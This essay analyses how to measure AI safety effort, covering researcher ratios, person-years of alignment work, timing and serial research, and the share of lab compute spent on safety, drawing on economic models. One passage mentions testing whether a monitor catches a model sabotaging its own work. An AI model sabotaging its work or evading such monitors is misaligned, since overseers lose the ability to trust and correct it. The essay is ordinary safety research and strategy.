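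In this formula, α is how strongly safety responds to compute, β is how strongly performance responds to compute, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If α equals θβ, only the ratio of the two kinds of compute matters. Otherwise the total matters too, for the same reason as with people.

Suppose α and β are both 1/2, as in one of the paper's examples, and a lab has a 75% chance of avoiding a disaster. If θ is 2 and the lab doubles both kinds of compute, its chance falls to about 68%. If θ is 1/2, its chance rises to about 78%. Danger can therefore rise or fall as the industry grows, even if the ratio stays the same. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so nobody knows which case is closer to reality.

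Of these models, this one is mathematically closest to C/S, but in it labs choose the ratio in response to prices and rivals. If θ is large enough, cheaper compute leads identical labs to expand performance so much that the chance of disaster rises. Jensen and colleagues found such results by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, so the results aren't mathematically proven.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) come closer to a ratio of people in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, because their safety input is a share of a firm's scarce resources. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less left for safety. They don't count researchers, but if we read "resources" as staff, the resources for speed divided by those for safety would be roughly C/S. They find that when more firms divide the same total resources, the industry shifts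 towards speed and AGI becomes more dangerous if it arrives.

So a merger could improve the ratio without anyone training new safety researchers, and a new competitor could make it worse even if it hired many of them. The effect of giving every firm more resources depends on how many firms there are. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both safety and speed. Above a certain number of firms, more resources make the outcome more dangerous. A low ratio may therefore be partly a sign of weak competition, which would make it a poor guide to what would happen if a new rival appeared.

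*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the closest published model of a race between capabilities and safety research. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (maximum speed). A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk can grow with the firm's distance above the threshold.

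This model is more realistic than a single finish line because safety has to keep up as AI improves, and being behind creates a risk of failure that builds up over time, rather than certain failure. If the risk stayed at 5% a year, the firms would have about a 61% chance of surviving ten years above the threshold. The safety input is a speed rather than a headcount. A g of 0.01 would mean that a racing firm advances 100 times as fast as safety.

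Faster safety progress makes firms more willing to slow down for it, but doesn't guarantee that they will. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. If risk rises steadily as capabilities get further ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. A pace ratio close to 1 to 1 would therefore not stop a race if each firm expected the other to keep going.

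*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), leaves out safety research, so firms can avoid further risk only by stopping development. Once safety progress is included, a pause can end, and its length depends on how fast safety advances. If the leader stops at a distance d above the threshold and safety advances by g per year, safety needs d ÷ g years to catch up.

During a pause in capabilities research, the time needed to finish safety research doesn't depend on how many capabilities researchers have stopped work. In the example where safety needs 2,000 person-years, 1,000 of them remain when dangerous AI becomes possible after ten years. If capabilities researchers stop at that point, 100 safety researchers need another ten years to finish. If the number of safety researchers doubles at the start of the pause, they need five.

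## When do total numbers and years of work matter more than the ratio?

The ratio stops mattering when the number of capabilities researchers doesn't affect the arrival date of dangerous AI. If chip supply and investment set that date, the total amount of safety work people do before then matters instead. 600 safety researchers with three years left get the same amount done whether 10,000 or 100,000 people work on capabilities.

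A comment on *a note about differential technological development* argues that scaling, which means building larger models with more computing power, is almost the only capabilities work that brings dangerous AI closer. That is probably too strong, since researchers had to invent the designs that labs now scale up. But if it is even roughly right, the ratio loses most of its importance. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away, and doubling the number of capabilities researchers would speed up progress by 10%. The ratio would double, but dangerous AI would arrive in about 2.7 years instead of three, and a safety field growing at its usual rate would lose about 12% of the work it could have done.

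### Work before a fixed date

McAleese's figures of 620 technical FTEs and 21% annual growth are enough for a rough forecast. If the field grows smoothly from S researchers, then:

person-years of work in T years = S × (1.21^T − 1) ÷ ln 1.21

If the field starts with 620 people and grows 21% a year, it does about 1,510 person-years of work over two years (620 × (1.21² − 1) ÷ ln 1.21). The table compares this forecast with two ways to get more done: doubling the growth rate to 42%, and delaying the arrival date by a year.

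| Years until arrival | 21% growth | 42% growth | 21% growth and one extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,510 | 1,800 | 2,510 |
| 3 | 2,510 | 3,290 | 3,720 |
| 4 | 3,720 | 5,420 | 5,180 |
| 5 | 5,180 | 8,440 | 6,960 |

With two years left, an extra year adds 1,000 person-years, while doubling the growth rate adds fewer than 300. Doubling the growth rate adds more than an extra year does only when the date is more than about 3.7 years away. The table also overstates the benefit of faster hiring, because it assumes that growth speeds up at once. If the speed-up takes a year and the date is three years away, the total is about 2,860 person-years instead of 3,290, a loss of more than half of the gain.

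Doubling the staff overnight would do much better, because it would double the total. That adds more than an extra year would, unless the date is less than about 15 months away. No training programme could produce 620 researchers that quickly, but the frontier labs have perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 capabilities researchers and could reassign some of them. The newcomers would need time to learn the field, so the real gain would be smaller.

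Uncertainty about the growth rate makes little difference over a few years. At 16% a year the field would do about 2,340 person-years of work in three years, and at 27% about 2,720. The starting headcount matters more. McAleese counted 620 people in September 2025. At 21% growth the field would have about 750 a year later, and starting from that number would raise every figure in the table by about a fifth. If he missed as many people as he found, every figure would double. Neither correction changes which option is best.

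### How much work has the field done already?

Another 2,510 person-years might be plenty or almost nothing, depending on how much work the problem needs. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to estimate this from history. It starts from a diagram by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that shows how hard alignment might be on a scale from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". P versus NP is a famous unsolved question in mathematics about whether a computer that can quickly check the answer to a problem can always find the answer quickly too.

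| Problem | Years | Estimated person-years | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety so far | 2001 to 2026 | 3,600 to 27,000 | Safety researchers, including part-timers |
| Steam-engine safety | about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 | Safety staff only, mostly boiler inspectors |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3 to 3.7 million | Everyone who contributed, not only safety staff |
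| P versus NP so far | 1971 to 2026 | 3,000 to 6,000 | Mathematicians, including some in related areas |

These numbers come largely from rough estimates that the essay's author got from Claude and ChatGPT. The estimates for AI safety differed widely. One from Claude was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, and one from ChatGPT was 12,000 to 26,000. Most of the difference came from how far each model scaled up McAleese's count to allow for people he had missed. The author couldn't find a clear reason for the difference, so the range in the table runs from the lowest estimate to the highest, with a small allowance for theoretical work on how neural networks learn.

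The low end is easy to check. If a field has always grown 21% a year and now has 620 people, its members have done about 3,250 person-years of work (620 ÷ ln 1.21). Adding McAleese's 489 non-technical staff, assuming the same growth, gives about 5,800, and doubling that to allow for people he missed gives about 11,600. The true figure therefore seems very unlikely to be near 27,000.

The steam-engine estimate has a mistake, or at least a gap. The line for boiler inspectors gives 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, but the note beside it describes 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, which is at least 22,500. Inspectors are also an odd comparison for AI researchers, because checking boilers for rust isn't research. Without them, the steam-engine estimate is only 2,600 to 9,500 person-years, and AI safety may already have passed it. The Apollo figure, by contrast, covers all of rocketry,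 because the author found safety too hard to separate from the rest of the engineering. The gap of a hundredfold or more between steam engines and Apollo therefore comes partly from counting different things.

The essay then compares how far each field had got after the same amount of effort. The author estimates that steam-engine safety reached 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, when engineers had nearly solved the problem, and that rocketry reached that total around 1950, when most informed people would have said that a Moon landing was at least decades away. The author thinks AI safety is somewhere between the two, and has a gut feeling that the work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the more routine parts.

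In five years, the field would go from 10% done to about 25% at 20% growth a year, or about 40% at 50% growth. It would finish in about 12.6 years at the slower rate and 7.5 at the faster one. These forecasts depend entirely on the growth rate and the guess of 10%. The person-year totals and the history make the guess more vivid, but the calculation doesn't use them. If the field were actually 30% done, it would finish in under seven years even at the slower rate.

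A reader commented on *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* that a year of research achieves more now than in the 1800s, because tools are better and results spread faster, and that a few outstanding people produce much of a field's progress. The author replied that the guess of 10% rests mostly on the last five years, so it already allows for modern productivity. This answers the point about tools but is a weaker answer to the one about outstanding people, because a total of person-years doesn't show whether the next thousand person-years will include work by any such people.

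*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* raises the more serious objection that steam engineers could learn from accidents. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and, according to one story, drove it into a wall. Later builders added brakes. If an AI much more capable than people goes wrong, nobody may be left to fix the design. A commenter replied that Olah's scale might just measure total effort, however people spend it. The scale would then already include the difficulty of getting things right on the first try, but the history of steam engines would be a poor guide to how much effort that takes.

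### What is a doubling of effort worth?

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their estimates of the effort needed should span several powers of ten. Each doubling of total effort then covers about the same share of the possibilities, so it adds about the same amount to the chance of success.

For example, suppose safety needs more than the 3,250 person-years done so far, and the true requirement is equally likely to fall within each of the next ten doublings. The tenth doubling ends at about 3.3 million person-years, close to the estimate for Apollo. The chance of finishing in time is then:

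chance of success = 10% × log₂(total person-years by the arrival date ÷ 3,250)

At 21% growth, the total doubles every 3.6 years, so the chance rises by about 2.75 percentage points for each year left before the date. It is about 8% with three years left and 14% with five. With three years left, doubling the growth rate would raise the chance to 10%, and having an extra year instead would raise it to 11%. All these percentages would be twice as high for someone who thought the problem needed at most five more doublings, or about 100,000 person-years in total.

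Under this rule, an extra person-year adds less to the chance of success when the total is already large. If the arrival date is three years away, the total by then will be about 5,760 person-years, and one more adds about 1 in 40,000. If the date is ten years away, the total will be about 21,900, and one more adds about 1 in 150,000. But a researcher who starts now and works until the date contributes three person-years in the first case and ten in the second. Her work raises the chance of success by about 1 in 13,000 in the first case and 1 in 15,000 in the second, so its effect hardly depends on the date.

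People sometimes estimate the value of a career in AI safety by dividing the field's chance of preventing disaster by the number of people in it. A commenter in an online discussion of one such estimate pointed out that this gives the average contribution, but someone choosing a career needs to know what one more person adds. In the ten-year example, the average person-year adds about 1 in 68,000, more than twice what one more person-year would add.

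The same commenter suggested that each doubling might cut the risk by 5 to 10% of its current level. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, one doubling would lower it to between 18% and 19%. A researcher who worked for the next three years would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by between 1 in 135,000 and 1 in 69,000. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion people still amounts to 80,000 lives saved on average.

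Someone else in the discussion doubted anyone could write down the true curve, and thought returns might even increase in places. A hundred well-chosen people in one organisation might solve a problem that one brilliant researcher never could. A Global Priorities Project post describes another exception. If part of a task is repetitive and predictable, the task can't be finished with less work than that part requires. Suppose safety needs 20,000 person-years of routine testing, like the boiler inspections. Going from 3,250 to 6,500 person-years would then give no chance of finishing, while going from 20,000 to 40,000 might make a large difference.

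The rule of equal gains per doubling is best seen as a reasonable starting point for people who don't know how big the problem is, rather than a finding about how safety research works.

### When is a year of work worth most?

A total of person-years counts a year of work in 2010 the same as a year in 2026, though they probably aren't equally valuable. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that a year of work can be worth ten times more or less depending on when someone does it.

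Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to know what will help against it. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may later find that AI works quite differently than they assumed, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

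Other kinds of work, however, are more valuable when done early. It helps to correct a mistaken strategy before people spend years on it, and to learn a skill before it is needed. Ord especially favoured growth, guessing that an hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on strategy, training and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. The exception was early research that would show whether a risk was real or make the subject academically respectable.

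Ord's advice depended on having a lot of time. In the survey he used, the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, new recruits had time to do more work than was lost in recruiting them. For example, a researcher might give up a year of her own work to train two newcomers, who then work full time. If human-level AI is ten years away, the newcomers contribute 18 person-years of work before it arrives. If it is two years away, they contribute two, and if it is one year away, they contribute none and her year is lost.

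Cotton-Barratt accepted most of Ord's argument but thought it neglected the chance that AI would come early. If AI comes soon, people who would have joined the field later can't help. Suppose AI is equally likely to be two or ten years away. By the logarithmic rule, one more person-year now is worth about 4.6 times as much in the two-year case, because less work will have been done by then. The two-year case therefore accounts for more than 80% of the value of that person-year.

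In 2015 Cotton-Barratt compared how valuable research would be for AI that arrives within 20 years and for AI that arrives in the following 50 years. He asked a few colleagues for guesses and used the medians. Work on early AI came out about three times as valuable when he counted only the direct value of the research. When he assumed instead that work on each problem would attract more work on it, work on later AI came out about one and a half times as valuable. But the guesses varied a lot, with estimates of how much more work the later problem would eventually receive ranging from 1.4 to 30 times as much.

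*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence, to maximize the chance of a good outcome. Real funders face a harder problem because they have to guess what other funders will do. They also have to plan without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and that the field as a whole should plan for a wide range of dates.

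Nearsightedness also affects how much past work should count. Most of the field only began to study chatbots around 2022, and some earlier research concerned kinds of AI that nobody has built. At 21% annual growth, about 1,420 of the field's 3,250 person-years fall in the last three years. If only those are useful, the next three years would nearly triple the amount of useful work, instead of raising it by 77%. An old field's total person-years may therefore overstate its progress, and new researchers may be worth more than the total suggests.

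### Work that more people can't speed up

So far a person-year has meant the same thing whether one person works for ten years or ten people work for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this is badly wrong for the safety research that matters most. In *a note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are made up of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in.

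Four researchers could do the long pieces while 36 others did the remaining 900 years of work, and all 40 would finish after 25 years. Four hundred researchers would also need 25 years, because the long pieces would still take that long. If AI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. If someone brings AI two years closer, they finish a year too late, even if the same person has done all 900 years of the other work for them.

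Soares thinks theory is the slow part of safety research. Many people can test today's chatbots at once, but he doubts extra staff would have helped Einstein reach general relativity much sooner. He also thinks fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation replaces them. If safety research has to go through three such cycles, he doesn't expect them to happen in the last five years before dangerous AI, however many people join by then.

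Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that slower economic growth might be good for AI safety. According to *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, the argument is that safety research depends more than other AI research on insights that build on one another, so it gains less when a richer economy can pay for more people. If he is right, doubling the number of researchers in both fields leaves the ratio unchanged but helps capabilities more. According to *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, Christiano appears to reject the claim that safety research is harder to divide among researchers.

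One commenter noted that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide among many people, which is why technology can advance so quickly in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that engineers first need a well-defined problem, which alignment didn't yet have. Another reader thought a complete theory might be unnecessary. If practical methods were good enough to align AI about as capable as people, researchers could use those systems to work out how to align the next ones.

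Ord was less sure about serial work than about any of his other points. The business examples he knew suggested that projects needed a head start of at most a couple of years. Those examples are weak evidence about theoretical work, though, because a software company usually knows what it is trying to make.

Another commenter asked whether the same reasoning applied to capabilities. If building dangerous AI also involves steps that nobody can hurry, adding capabilities researchers won't bring it much closer once there are enough people to do the other steps. Its arrival date is then nearly fixed even if hardware isn't the bottleneck, and knowing the ratio or the number of safety researchers doesn't help much in predicting which side will finish first.

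Nobody has shown whether safety research contains a step that takes 25 years. Much of the recent progress has come from experiments on existing models, which many groups can do at once. If there is a long theoretical step, very few people seem to be working on it, given how few theory papers Silva found.

More people could still help with theory, because nobody knows which line of thought will work and different groups can try different ones. If each idea independently has a 10% chance of being right, ten groups following different ideas have a 65% chance that at least one of them is on a useful path, compared with 10% for a single group. The extra groups wouldn't make any one idea quicker to work out, so they would all need to start early enough to finish.

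## Is the share of computing power a better measure than headcount?

At the frontier labs, the share of computing power used for safety is probably a better measure of experimental safety research than the share of staff working on safety. But it misses researchers who work mostly with pen and paper, and outsiders have almost no reliable figures for it.

Much safety research consists of experiments on large models. Testing whether a monitor can catch a model sabotaging its own work, for example, may require running the model thousands of times and training several versions of it. If a researcher has enough chips for one such experiment a month and ideas for ten, a second researcher would add little, but twice as many chips would let her run twice as many experiments. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting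 group, points out that some safety work needs a lot of compute for research, and some needs it while a model is in use, for example to monitor the model more closely.

Headcount also becomes a worse guide as compute per person grows. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion a year later, according to figures Gan takes from the company's stock-market filing. Its staff grew about 2.5-fold a year, so spending per employee rose by around 60%. If its safety team had grown as fast as the company but received no extra chips, the team's share of staff would have stayed the same while its share of compute fell by three-quarters.

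Compute is also easier to measure than people's attention. Gan cites Sastry and colleagues (2024) for the point that compute is detectable and quantifiable, and Heim and colleagues (2024) for the point that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Outsiders can estimate totals as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* compares the computing capacity of five developers from 2023 to 2025. It has to estimate the chips each developer uses rather than owns, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta own huge numbers that also serve the rest of the company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimates cover compute for research, development and inference. They could serve as the total for calculating safety's share, but they don't show how much of the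 compute goes to safety.

### What a compute count misses

A theorist who works on how to specify a safe goal needs little more than a laptop, so her work hardly appears in a count of compute. The same is true of the slow theoretical work that Soares considers most important. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* describes the view that theory and old, small models such as GPT-2 are enough for much or most of the important safety work. If that is right, a lab that devotes a tiny share of its compute to safety might still be doing plenty of safety work.

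A lab could also raise its safety share of compute without doing more useful research. It could run every safety experiment twice, or count the filters that check customers' questions as safety compute, in which case the share would rise whenever it sold more filtered answers.

The hardest problem is deciding which runs are for safety. A cloud provider may see that a lab is training a model on human preferences, but not whether the aim is to stop the model from lying or to make it more popular. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. Labs also know far more about their own work than a regulator does.

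A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* argued that the title's question can't be answered from public data, because the labs publish so little of their work on frontier language models.

### A lab with three uses for its chips

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled what a larger safety share might achieve. A lab in his model divides its compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

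x + s + i = 1

At what he calls full speed, capability research gets 50% of the compute, ten times the 5% that safety research gets. Customers get the other 45%. Extra compute for safety has to come from capability research or from customers.

The model covers the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the lab's total compute doubles every six. The pace of progress is:

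pace of capability = research productivity of the current model × √(compute for capability research)

The first term rises as models improve, because they do part of the research. The square root means halving capability research's share cuts the pace to about 71% of what it would have been, not 50%. The lab also reaches the later stages with more chips than it would have had at full speed. Halving the share therefore lengthens the whole period only from 18 months to 22.1.

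Safety knowledge builds up at a speed that depends on safety's share:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

The speed of learning is 1 when the share of compute is 5%. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns by studying models it has already released. Dedicated compute has diminishing returns for the other half, so quadrupling the share from 5% to 20% only doubles that half and makes learning 1.5 times as fast overall. The last column below is calculated from the productivity Gan assumes for safety research.

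| Safety's share of compute | Speed of learning | Months needed to halve the danger from a given system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Even a lab that used all its chips for safety research would learn less than three times as fast as one that used 5% of them. This estimate depends heavily on the guess that half of learning needs no compute. If the true figure were nine-tenths, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 20% would speed up learning by only 10%. If it were zero, the same increase would double the speed of learning.

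The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet, has two sources. A capable model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous however slowly the lab does it. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from advancing) × e^(−S)

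Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year. The monthly hazards add up to an H of 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is about 11%, because the catastrophe can happen only once. At full speed, H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%. Unlike in the simple race between two jobs, safety research has no endpoint here, and each addition to knowledge lowers the danger from everything that comes later.

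### What more safety compute achieves

Gan first takes the extra safety compute from customers and leaves capability research at 50%. He limits the customers' loss to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. With constant shares, safety can then rise from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%.

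Giving safety more compute early works better than giving it a constant share, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger. In one plan, safety gets 25.8% of compute until capability is 30% of the way to its endpoint, which takes about 12 months, and then goes back to 5%. This lowers the probability to 52.1%. Over the 18 months, the plan uses slightly less of the lab's total compute for safety than the constant plan, about 14.1% instead of 14.8%. With twelve stages instead of two, the probability falls to 51%.

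If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14%. The plan cuts H by just under half in both cases, but the probability falls by 11 percentage points instead of 24.

None of these percentages is an estimate of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about how fast this period would go and how hard alignment is. The same example puts the risk at around 40% if outside assessors could hold companies to a risk limit. Gan instead uses 40% as the risk after a 12-month pause in capability research, and chooses the productivity of safety research that would produce that result. Gan therefore assumes that safety research is quite productive. The twelve-stage plan would leave a risk of 58% if the pause cut the risk only to 50%, and 43% if the pause cut it to 30%.

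Gan also chose the 50-5-45 split, the square roots and the amount of learning that needs no compute. The table shows how much the assumptions about safety research matter. In every row, capability research keeps 50% of compute and the dangers of the systems themselves stay the same.

| Assumption about safety research | Risk with a 5% safety share | Risk with a 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 75% | 58% |
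| 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
| Half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Knowledge loses value as models get stronger | 87% | 77% |
| Learning depends partly on the amount of compute | 59% | 35% |

If safety research is 1.5 times as productive as in the main case, a lab with a 5% share is safer than a lab with a 14.5% share in the main case. If it is a quarter as productive, raising the share from 5% to 14.5% lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Metering chips wouldn't show how productive safety research is. The model also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger continued at its final level and faded only as safety knowledge grew, the risk with a 14.5% share would be 99%.

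Gan's paper on risk ceilings describes the same problem from a regulator's point of view. The regulator wants to promise that monthly hazard will stay below a low ceiling and that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months late. To meet the ceiling, safety knowledge has to reduce the danger from the final system by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. At 2.9 months per halving, this takes 17.2 months with every chip used for safety research. Development can last 30 months at most. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises, whatever share of the chips is used for safety.

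The paper does describe a plan that could work if safety research is productive enough. The lab first puts all its compute into safety, and later follows the same development path it would have taken at full speed. Since compute quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late can keep up the original pace with one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half, which leaves more for safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough, the risk falls to 8%. But customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two.

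### When should capability research pay?

Taking compute from capability research slows progress, while taking it from customers leaves the pace unchanged. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new system arrives, but it also means that each dangerous system is in use for longer. At the constant 14.8% share, the extra research time matters more, so a percentage point of compute taken from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

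Taking safety compute from capability research also hurts customers, because slower research means they wait longer for better models. How much they lose depends on what the lab can do with its research chips after the 18 months. If those chips can serve customers immediately, customers' share of compute jumps from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot with every month of delay. It is then better to take the safety compute from customers during the 18 months. If the chips are suited only to training, customers stay at 45% and lose much less from delay, so some of the safety compute should come from capability research as well. In Gan's main case, the two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5% of compute.

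For a small increase in safety compute, it makes little difference whether the compute comes only from customers or also from capability research. When the research chips can't serve customers later, also cutting capability research lowers the risk only from 51% to 50.1%. The difference is much larger if society is willing to give up a lot. If customers can lose 69% of the value of their services during the period, taking compute only from them leaves a risk of about 30%. Also cutting capability research lowers the risk to 21% if the research chips can serve customers later, and to 14.5% if they can't. Cutting research helps more in this case because customers have so little compute left that taking more hurts them badly.

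Extra compute for safety research should also come from capability research if capability research already has a very large share. Above 64% of compute, losing one percentage point delays progress so little that capability research is the better source, even if all its chips could later serve customers. Anthropic may be above that threshold. Its filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for research alone could be below 64%.

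The argument for slowing capability research weakens if safety research achieves very little. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as in Gan's main case, taking compute from capability research reduces hazard less than taking it from customers, because the extra months add exposure but hardly any knowledge.

Safety's share of compute isn't enough on its own to compare risk, as two of Gan's plans show. When the research chips can't serve customers later, the best plan with constant shares gives safety 14.3%, cuts capability research to 40.7%, and leaves a risk of 54.8%. The plan that takes compute only from customers gives safety slightly more, 14.8%, but leaves a risk of 57.7%. The ratio of capability compute to safety compute ranks the two plans correctly, at about 2.8 to 1 for the safer plan and 3.4 to 1 for the other.

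*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which three labs race each other. Making every lab give safety 25% of its compute lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule on capability research lowers it to 4.1%, with safety still at 5% of compute, by lengthening the period from 18 months to 69. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a period that long requires capability research to get less than 0.1% of compute, so nearly all compute goes to customers. A regulator who saw only the safety share would notice no difference between the race and the common rule, but the ratio of capability to safety compute would drop from 10 to 1 to less than 1 to 50. I am wary of the 4.1%, which depends on labs obeying the rule for nearly six years, but the comparison is a good reason to measure both the capability share and the safety share.

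### Does the share matter, or the amount?

In Gan's main case, a 5% share of computing power always produces safety knowledge at the same speed, even though the number of chips in that share grows eightfold in 18 months. Capability research, however, speeds up as chips are added. This pessimistic assumption about safety might be right if a shortage of people or ideas limits safety research, but it is hard to believe if a shortage of chips is holding up experiments.

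Gan also tries a version in which the half of learning that needs compute grows with the square root of the lab's total compute. After a year, the lab has four times as many chips, so a 5% share produces knowledge 1.5 times as fast as it did at the start. In the main case, the lab would have to quadruple safety's share to get the same speed. The risk at full speed falls from 75% to 59% with the shares unchanged. Raising safety's share to 14.5% then removes 24 percentage points of risk instead of 17, so the share matters more when total compute also affects learning.

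In Gan's equations for dividing compute between safety and customers, growth in a lab's compute doesn't change the case for spending on safety early. The same share of compute produces more safety knowledge later, when the lab has more chips, but it also becomes more valuable to customers, and the two effects cancel. There are still reasons to spend on safety early, because early knowledge protects against more of the danger and customers get more out of the same amount of compute later, when the models are better.

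If the amount of computing power spent on safety matters, shares at different labs aren't directly comparable. A lab with a million chips and a 5% safety share uses 50,000 of them for safety, while a lab with 100,000 chips and a 20% share uses 20,000. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, the compute-dependent part of safety research moves about 1.6 times as fast at the larger lab. But if both labs use half of their chips for capability research, capability research moves about 3.2 times as fast there. The larger lab produces more safety knowledge but also reaches dangerous systems sooner, so the smaller lab has the better balance.

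If every lab publishes its safety research, the industry's total safety compute could be a better guide to what researchers know than any one lab's share. If labs keep their research private, a cautious small lab can't rely on what its larger rival has learned.

### What labs have promised and disclosed

In the best-known commitment, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning AI far more capable than people. That amount is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the total grows. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity and its total then doubled every year, the safety share would fall to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 1.25% after four.

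OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within a year, with three years of the pledge left. The company could have given the compute to other safety researchers, so the team's closure doesn't prove that the compute went to other work. Only records of what ran on the chips could show how much of the pledge OpenAI kept.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher target, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This target covers salaries as well as chips, and ethical use is broader than preventing catastrophe. If a lab applied the target only to its research compute, starting from Gan's full-speed shares, safety would get about 18% of all its compute and capability research about 37%. By Gan's equations, safety research would then produce knowledge about 1.46 times as fast,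 and the 18-month period would last nearly 20 months.

According to Gan, Anthropic published an estimate in September 2026 that safety used about 6% of its research compute in one week. Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels. The share is less than a fifth of what Bengio and his colleagues wanted, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. If 73% of Anthropic's compute went to research, 6% of that would be about 4.4% of the total, close to the 5% in Gan's model.

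The commitments and estimates are percentages of different totals, so they can't be compared directly. Where possible, the last column of the table converts them to the ratio of capability compute to safety compute.

| Figure | Safety's share | Share of what | Capability to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's full-speed case | 5% | All compute | 10 to 1 |
| Anthropic, one week in 2026 | About 6% | Research compute | About 16 to 1 |
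| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Depends on later growth |
| Call by Bengio and co-authors | At least a third | Research and development budgets | At most 2 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project's example | At least 25% | All compute | At most 1 to 5 |

Anthropic's 16 to 1 compute ratio can be compared with its ratio of people. By Glass.ai's broad count of safety staff, the company has roughly 5 to 9 capabilities researchers for each safety worker. If the compute and staff figures used the same definition of safety, each capabilities researcher would have about two to three times as much compute as each safety worker. With McAleese's narrower count of 40 safety researchers, there are 14 to 28 capabilities researchers for each one, and the gap in compute disappears or reverses. Because the result depends on how safety staff are counted, it isn't clear whether safety researchers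 at Anthropic get less compute per person than capabilities researchers.

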